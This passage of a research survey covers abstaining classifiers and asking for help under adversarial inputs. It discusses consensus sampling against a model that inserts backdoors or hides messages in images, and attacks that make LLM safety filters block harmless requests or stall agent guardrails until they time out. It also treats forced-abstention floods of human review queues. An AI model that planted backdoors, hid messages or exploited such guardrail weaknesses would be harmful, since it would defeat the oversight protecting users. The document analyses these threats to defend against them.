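The mentor's policy in this example involves 10,000 unrelated choices. The positive result excludes such cases by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension. The inputs must also be smooth, meaning that an adversary may choose the distribution of each input but can't concentrate it on a few points, unless the class has finite Littlestone dimension, in which case the adversary may choose the inputs freely. The agent then does the following in each round:

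1. It draws a policy from a weighted list that approximates the class, and takes that policy's action as its proposal. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. It looks for the nearest input in its record of unfamiliar cases at which the mentor took the proposed action. If this input is farther away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record. Otherwise it goes ahead.

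The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the threshold limits the harm from each. If the mentor took the same action at an input within distance r, a wrong action adds at most L·r to the risk.

For inputs with n coordinates and T rounds, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With one coordinate and a million rounds, these bounds are 1% and 100,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms.

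*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents whose actions affect their later situations and who must also earn a reward. Without help, such an agent has no good way to decide whether to try a new action, which might lead to lasting success or to ruin. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start from the same situation, after which their situations may diverge. An agent that ruins its prospects early therefore loses reward in every later round.

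The same algorithm works here. If an agent's total added risk is at most r under every payoff that satisfies local generalization, its situations stay close to the mentor's, and its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)·r. The regret and the number of queries then grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, so both approach zero as a fraction of T as T grows.

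They vanish slowly. Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, this expression is about 32,000 for one coordinate and 534,000 for ten. The second figure would mean asking in more than half of all rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It must measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

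### Withholding an output that too few models support

Comparing a program's choice with an expert's works less well for text, because two careful experts would rarely write the same thing. Inspecting the output may not help either, because code can contain a deliberate flaw, and an image a secret message, that no feasible inspection can detect. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead compare the probabilities that several models assign to the same output.

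Their algorithm combines k models and competes with the safest s of them, although which models those are is unknown. It must be able to draw outputs from every model and compute the probability that each model gives to any output. The developer also chooses a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has two steps.

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to y, divided by the average of all k.

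If no round returns an output, the system abstains.

Suppose there are three models, s = 2, and the only possible outputs are sound code and code with a backdoor. Models 1 and 2 are fairly safe, and model 3 always inserts the backdoor.

| | Sound code | Code with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under model 1 | 99% | 1% |
| Probability under model 2 | 97% | 3% |
| Probability under model 3 | 0% | 100% |
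| Average of the two smallest | 48.5% | 2% |
| Average of all three | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Chance of being returned once drawn | 74.2% | 5.8% |

A single round returns sound code with probability 48.5% and the backdoor with probability 2%, and otherwise returns nothing. With up to five rounds (R = 5), the system abstains 3.0% of the time and returns the backdoor 3.8% of the time. One of the three models picked at random would return the backdoor 34.7% of the time.

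The risk bound holds for any set of unsafe outputs, even if nobody can define or recognize them. The probability of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, this limit is 5 × 2% = 10%. The bound is useful only if those models produce unsafe outputs much less often than once in R attempts.

The abstention rate depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models of which two are safe, the system abstains with a probability of at most

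(1 − overlap/2)^R.

The overlap in the example is 98%, so the bound for R = 5 is 3.5%, close to the true 3.0%. If the overlap were 20%, bringing the bound below 5% would take 29 rounds, and the risk bound would rise to 29 times the average risk of the safe models. For larger groups, Kalai and colleagues prove a similar bound whenever more than half of the models are safe.

Small overlap is the most serious practical obstacle. Two harmless models, one using British spelling and the other American, would hardly overlap on long texts. Unless models are designed to overlap, their overlap can shrink exponentially with output length. The method is better suited to constrained answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula.

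If all the models are unsafe in the same way, the system is unsafe too. Suppose all three models insert the backdoor 90% of the time. The two averages are then equal for each output, so the system never abstains and returns the backdoor 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

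They tested the method on images, with 30 prompts and three sources. Two sources were ordinary runs of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. They acknowledge that this was an easy test. The two ordinary sources had the same distribution, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave all its probability to a single image. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%.

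The method also limits how much a hidden message can reveal. One response leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2.3 bits for R = 4, while the card number takes 67 bits to encode. But the limit applies to each response, so the whole number could leak over about 29 responses.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling becomes much less secure when an adversary controls the unsafe models. The risk bound still holds under such control, so an attack can only raise the risk as far as the bound or cause more abstentions. The paper proposes a variant that records how often the group of models accepts outputs and excludes models that appear unsafe for the task.

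### Detecting an attack or answering it correctly

A system that receives a malicious input can either recognize that something is wrong or give a good answer anyway. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a system that can do one can also do the other. In their setup, a trainer produces a model f, an attacker studies f and submits a batch of inputs, and a defender responds.

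- In defence by detection, the defender flags the batch or lets f answer it. If there is no flag, f must have a low error rate on the batch.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender flags the batch or gives its own answers, which may differ from those of f. If there is no flag, these answers must have a low error rate.

In both cases, f must do well on ordinary inputs, and the defender must rarely flag an ordinary batch. All the guarantees hold with high probability against attackers with limited computing time. Detection is essentially PQ learning with one decision for the whole batch.

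A classification task has a defence by detection exactly when it has one by mitigation. We can turn a detector into a mitigator by letting f answer whatever the detector doesn't flag. We can turn a mitigator into a detector by comparing its answers with those of f and flagging the batch if they differ too much.

Suppose the permitted error rate is 1% and the batch has 1,000 inputs. On an ordinary batch, f and the mitigator each make at most about 20 errors, so they differ on at most about 40 inputs. We flag any batch on which they differ on more than 40. If an attack makes f wrong on more than 70 inputs and we still don't flag the batch, the mitigator must also be wrong on more than 30, which its guarantee makes unlikely. Unlike Tramèr's conversion for small perturbations, this conversion takes little extra computation and places no limit on how the attacker changes the inputs.

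The comparison requires each input to have one correct label. Two good summaries of the same article may not share a sentence, so a detector that compared them would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for some generative tasks no detector works, although mitigation is possible.

The task has inputs at increasing levels of difficulty. A valid answer to an input of level k is an input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. Producing answers at level k takes about k training samples, because each input carries a cryptographic proof that someone holds enough of them. Half of ordinary inputs are encrypted with a method that allows computation on the data without decrypting it.

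Suppose f has learned from 10,000 samples and can answer inputs up to about level 10,000. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back to f as the next input. After about 200 steps, f has produced an input that is too hard for f to answer. The attacker encrypts this input and submits the result. A detector can't distinguish the attack input from an ordinary encrypted input, so it must either miss the attack or flag ordinary inputs.

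A mitigator can counter an attack without recognizing it. After training, it draws a few hundred fresh samples that the attacker never sees, which makes it slightly stronger than f. The hardest input anyone can extract from f is only about 100 levels above what f can answer, so the stronger model can handle it. In general, if f uses K samples, mitigation takes on the order of √K more. Detection fails even if the detector may use any number of samples polynomial in K and the attacker uses only a constant number.

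The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: a form of encryption that allows such computation, short proofs that reveal nothing else, and signatures that nobody can forge. It also uses a task built for the purpose. The theorem rules out a general method for turning mitigation into detection when many outputs are valid, but it provides no evidence that any particular jailbreak of a real language model is undetectable. The mitigator also works only if the attacker has far fewer than K samples, because an attacker with as many samples as the trainer could build harder inputs without using f.

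## Who deals with the rejected inputs: forced abstention and the cost of human review

PQ learning and stream learning don't penalize abstaining on an adversary's inputs, and min-max abstention adds only a small fixed penalty. In practice, each rejected input still has to be dealt with, often by a person who reviews it. An adversary can exploit this with forced abstention, an attack that aims to make the classifier abstain rather than err. The attack takes little skill against a learner that rejects unfamiliar inputs, because the attacker only has to send enough of them.

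### The workload during an attack

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages a day and its classifier rejects 1% of ordinary ones. People review every rejected message, and each reviewer handles 200 a day, or one every two and a half minutes. When all the messages are ordinary, there are 10,000 to review each day, so the platform employs 50 reviewers.

If an attacker supplies 5% of the traffic and the classifier rejects all of the attacker's messages, people must review those 50,000 messages a day, plus 9,500 of the 950,000 ordinary ones. The total rises from 10,000 to 59,500 reviews a day, which would take about 298 reviewers. Each further percentage point of traffic from the attacker adds 9,900 reviews a day, or about 50 reviewers.

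If the platform keeps its 50 reviewers, the backlog grows by 49,500 messages a day. The figures in the last column apply if the reviewers take the oldest messages first.

| Day of the attack | Backlog at the end of the day | Wait for a message rejected that evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,500 | 5 days |
| 2 | 99,000 | 10 days |
| 7 | 346,500 | 35 days |
| 30 | 1,485,000 | 149 days |

The backlog doesn't shrink when the attack stops, because ordinary messages already keep all 50 reviewers busy. Ten additional reviewers would need about 173 days to clear the backlog from a one-week attack.

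### What the guarantee limits

The guarantee limits the 9,500 rejections of ordinary messages, whatever the attacker sends. The bound on total rejections grows with the attacker's share of the traffic, so the guarantee doesn't limit the other 50,000 rejections.

The guarantee also doesn't determine which ordinary inputs the classifier rejects. In an earlier example, a 1% rejection rate on P could mean rejecting half of what a small group sends. We can infer from the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues that a classifier may even reject everything from a group, if the group makes up a smaller fraction of P than the permitted rejection rate ε. Suppose ε is 1% and 0.8% of ordinary messages are in a minority language. The classifier could reject all 7,600 messages in that language and only 1,900 of the other 942,400. Its overall rejection rate would be exactly 1%, even though it rejected every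 minority-language message and only about 0.2% of the rest.

Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it could reject a group's new messages only if they differ from those in the training data. Nearly all new inputs differ in this way when they are long messages or photographs.

If a group makes up a fraction g of P, the guarantee limits the group's rejection rate only to ε/g. To promise the speakers of the minority language a rate of at most 5%, the developer needs an overall rate of at most 0.04%. For a fixed error limit, Rejectron's bound on rejections is roughly inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so lowering it from 1% to 0.04% takes about 25 times as many training and test inputs.

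An attacker may also be able to choose whose inputs get rejected. In the earlier run on intervals, Rejectron rejected a region around the 300 inputs that an adversary had packed into one gap. It would also have rejected any ordinary input in that region. An attacker could imitate the messages of a group that is rare in the training data. The total number of false rejections would stay within the bound, but more of them would be of that group's messages.

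### Attacks on other people's inputs

Abstaining on an altered input never counts as a false rejection, so if an attacker can change what other people submit, the classifier could reject all of those submissions and still satisfy the guarantee.

An attacker can make a language model's safety filter reject harmless requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) considers an attacker who knows the filter's parameters and tampers, for example through phishing, with the template that a user's software adds to each request. Inserting about 30 characters, with no openly harmful content, made the Llama Guard 3 filter block over 97% of harmless requests. In another test, a ChatGPT model fine-tuned on 20 poisoned examples refused 78% of harmless requests.

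More recent work treats needless blocking as an availability problem. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a guard blocked 76% to 81% of harmless texts chosen to be hard for it. These rates indicate what a determined attacker might achieve, not how often the guard blocks ordinary traffic.

An attacker can also slow the filter down. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies guardrails that are themselves language models and check the actions of an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The attack keeps the guardrail reasoning until it times out. Harmless agents that shared the guardrail completed 23.3% less work and waited 113 to 146 seconds behind the blocked check. A more capable guardrail may not help, because the attack relies on the model following instructions, which more capable models do better.

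In learning to defer, a router sends each input to a classifier or one of several experts, whichever is likely to do best. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attack the router with small changes to the input. They suggest that an attacker could collude with an expert who is paid per case and steer more cases to that expert.

The test used CIFAR-100 images and three simulated experts, each assigned some of the 100 categories. Each expert had a 94% chance of being right in its own categories, and the weakest expert had only a few categories. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

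| Router | No attack | Attack that disrupts the routing | Attack that steers images to the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Trained with their defence | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by almost six percentage points and prevents most of the damage. The real loss is too hard to minimize directly, so the router is trained to minimize an approximation to it. The theorem shows that if the router comes close to the best approximate loss, and the underlying classifier is itself close to the best possible, then the router also comes close to the best real loss under attack. The theorem doesn't certify that any particular input will reach the right expert, and it covers only small changes to inputs.

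*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the attacks and the defence to systems that learn classification and routing together. An attacker can then aim for either a wrong label or a needless deferral, such as deferral of an input the classifier would have labelled correctly.

Both defences make it harder to misdirect someone else's input, but an attacker can still send 50,000 strange inputs that need an expert. The defences' loss functions add a fixed penalty for each consultation, so they don't account for the possibility that an expert with a long queue has no time left.

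### Who waits for a review

Even without an attack, abstention tends to affect some groups more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining on uncertain inputs can raise average accuracy while widening the differences between groups. A developer who looks only at the average would miss this. The method worked well for models that were equally accurate on all groups before abstaining.

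*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) compares two rejection methods for a model that predicts income. When the first method rejected only uncertain predictions, the false negative rate differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. The second method also rejected predictions that were likely to be unfair. It halved the widest gap to 20 points but improved overall performance slightly less than the first.

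Small groups are at a particular disadvantage because a model has little data about them and so is often uncertain. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes deciding such cases by consistency with the larger groups that contain the small group. The system would abstain only if the evidence ruled out every consistent prediction.

These studies examine models that abstain when uncertain, and none tests Rejectron. But Rejectron abstains where classifiers that fit the training data disagree, and these classifiers can disagree more on a group with few training inputs.

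Abstention harms people partly by making them wait. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe a lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Among equally creditworthy applicants, those whose group is rare in the data more often get a slow manual review, and the result depends more on the individual officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold for abstaining is the same for everyone. To justify it, the lender would have to consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model, and show that abstaining is a proportionate way to reduce wrong decisions.

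On legal grounds, they prefer the alternative of showing the officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. They leave open whether this improves decisions. They also assume that nobody manipulates the uncertainty estimates, which is more plausible for a lender than for a spam filter. If an attacker has chosen an input because the classifier gets it wrong, showing the prediction could mislead the reviewer.

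### Abstention as a pretext

An operator can also use abstention to avoid people it would rather not serve. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender whose model labels such applicants "uncertain". The lender then sends them through a review so tedious that many give up.

A model can be trained to abstain on a targeted group of people. For everyone outside the group, the network learns as usual. For people in the group, it learns to give the correct label only a slightly higher probability than the others, such as 60% against 40%. If the system abstains below 70% confidence, it then abstains on the whole group, even though the label it ranks first is usually right.

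In a test on loan data, the targets were people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy rose only from 91.7% to 91.8% overall and from 93.6% to 93.7% within the group, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues propose checking calibration instead, because the model's confidence on the targeted group is far lower than its accuracy. In the loan test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it reached 11 points in the confidence range that the attack targeted. The lender may not want to reveal its model, so it gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which is cryptographic evidence that it used its real model and computed the figures correctly. The proof reveals nothing else about the model.

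For the loan model, the proof takes 0.42 seconds per person in the auditor's reference data, or 70 minutes for 10,000 people. For a large network that estimates age from photographs, it takes about 333 seconds per image, or 39 days for 10,000 images. The audit also fails if the reference data contains too few people from the targeted group. Even when a model is poorly calibrated, that doesn't prove bad intent.

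Rejectron has no confidence scores to calibrate, so an auditor would have to compare rejection rates between groups. The overall rejection rate isn't enough, since a dishonest operator can reject an entire group smaller than ε and still satisfy the guarantee.

### How well people decide the rejected cases

A rejected input counts as neither right nor wrong in the theorems, but the person who reviews it can make a mistake. If reviewers are wrong on 5% of the 59,500 rejected messages, they add 2,975 errors a day. At an error rate of about 17%, they add 10,000, which is the most the classifier can make if err(Q) is at most 1%.

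The mix of cases reviewers receive may also make them less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. A learning-to-defer algorithm had selected all the images for human review. Some participants saw equal numbers of both kinds, while others saw far more of one kind. Those with an unbalanced set were less accurate on the more common kind, whichever it was.

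Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even mix of galaxies and began to doubt their own judgment after a long run of smooth ones. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the drop in accuracy. If it is right, telling reviewers what mix to expect should help.

Older research on visual search found the opposite mistake: people overlook more targets when targets make up no more than about 10% of the cases. Pesenti and colleagues report that researchers have observed this in simulated airport screening with trained staff and in real breast-cancer screening. Both effects may be real, because classifying a galaxy is a different task from finding a hidden object.

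Even without an attacker, the cases deferred to humans often overrepresent some classes. Pesenti and colleagues also trained three deferral algorithms on chest X-rays, with only 3.2% of the training images in the rarer class. When the systems deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class.

An attacker can make the queue far more lopsided. Suppose 30% of the ordinary messages in the platform's queue break its rules. If the attacker adds 50,000 strange but harmless messages, the share of rule-breaking messages falls to 4.8%, low enough for reviewers to start overlooking them. If the attacker's messages all break the rules, the share rises to 89%, and the galaxy experiment suggests that reviewers might wrongly pass some of them. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment had no adversary and used a task that needs no expertise. It is also weak evidence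 about vigilance over months of full-time work, since Pesenti and colleagues showed each person only 150 images to avoid fatigue.

Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and others on people who overrule a model's predictions. Most overrides were no better than chance or favoured groups that already had an advantage. A few people improved on the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

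### Remedies and their costs

The platform could set a quota on how many reviews each account can cause. If the attacker has 1,000 accounts and the quota is five reviews a day, the attack adds 5,000 reviews instead of 50,000, and about 73 reviewers can handle the total. The same quota doesn't affect an attacker with 10,000 accounts. Quotas therefore work only if accounts are hard to obtain, which usually means asking honest users to identify themselves. They also penalize people whose ordinary messages the classifier often rejects, such as speakers of the minority language.

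Alternatively, the platform could cap the number of messages that people review. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a system that lets the developer set the share of skin images sent to clinicians. When there is an attacker, a cap forces the classifier to answer inputs it should have rejected. If the platform reviews a random 10,000 of the 59,500 rejected messages and lets the classifier answer the rest, about 41,600 of the attacker's messages get an automatic answer. If those answers are all wrong, they alone raise the error rate to 4.2%, above the guaranteed 1%.

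Kalai and Kanade use a constant cost α for each abstention, but a platform could raise α as its reviewers get busier. In the interval run with 1,000 test inputs, suppose an attacker puts 60 inputs into each of five gaps, and the next-fullest ten gaps hold ten each. To reduce the worst case by one error, the min-max learner must abstain once in each of the five gaps. At α = 0.1 this costs 0.5, so the learner abstains about 250 times and risks only ten errors. At α = 0.5 it costs 2.5, so the learner answers everything and risks 60 errors. An attacker could therefore send harmless strange inputs first to raise α, and then send the inputs on which it wants wrong answers.

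The platform can set a default for messages that nobody has time to review. If it holds back all 49,500 of them, it stops the attack but also delays about 7,900 ordinary messages a day. The guarantee limits these delays to at most 1% of ordinary traffic, even if the platform has no reviewers. If the platform delivers unreviewed messages instead, most of the attack gets through.

Some systems have a default that avoids the worst mistake. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's account of its own product, describes software that checks whether a health insurer should approve a treatment. The software either recommends approval or sends the case to human review, so it never recommends refusal. Human review delays the decision, and patients would wait longer if someone flooded the queue.

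When an agent's guardrail runs out of time, neither allowing the action nor blocking it is entirely safe. *From Shield to Target* warns that allowing it may let a dangerous action through without an alert. In one case, an agent completed its task although ten checks had timed out. If the action is blocked instead, the attacker has succeeded in stopping the agent.

**Refusing the whole batch** requires no review of individual messages but lets an attacker block classification for everyone. If the platform refuses any batch with a rejection rate above 5%, an attacker can do this with just over 4% of the traffic.

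Because Rejectron rejects messages in large regions, reviewers may be able to label a sample from each region instead of every rejected message. With an error limit of 1%, each round of the algorithm removes a region that contains more than 10,000 of the day's 1,000,000 messages, so the 59,500 rejected messages come from at most five regions. Reviewers could label 300 random messages from each, or at most 1,500 in total. If all 300 have the same label, then with 95% confidence less than 1% of the messages in that region have the other label, and the platform can make one decision for the whole region. If the labels are mixed, someone still has to review the messages individually or apply the default. An attacker can deliberately cause mixed labels by imitating ordinary messages, and a mistake about a whole region could affect thousands of people at once.

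### The case for abstaining and the case against

Suppose again that a review costs $2 and a wrong answer $20. Without abstention, an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it 50,000 times a day, costing the platform $1,000,000. With abstention, reviewing all 59,500 rejected messages costs $119,000. The platform also notices the attack on the first day, because the review queue is six times as long as usual, whereas wrong answers may go unnoticed for weeks. The reviewers also produce correct labels, which the platform can add to its training data so that the classifier can handle similar messages without review.

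Supporters can also point out that forced abstention is a much weaker attack than forced error if a safe default exists. The attacker can keep the reviewers busy, but can't make the classifier reject more than a fraction ε of unaltered ordinary messages. A classifier that must always answer has no comparable limit on the harm an attacker can cause.

But the attacker decides how much the platform spends. Sending 50,000 strange messages may cost almost nothing, while the additional reviews cost $99,000 a day, or about $36 million a year. The theorems don't account for this expense, because they assume that these abstentions are free or have a price that stays the same when there are six times as many. If the platform can't pay, it has to return to automatic answers or leave people waiting.

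Abstention also sends the most difficult inputs to human reviewers, whose accuracy no theorem guarantees, and the attacker can influence the number and mix they receive. Kalai and Kanade say that abstaining can spare marginal groups from wrong answers but can also be unfair to them, and that it is no excuse for failing to collect representative data. Operators have another reason to collect such data, because attacks take up reviewers' time and each ordinary message the classifier can answer frees a reviewer to handle another.
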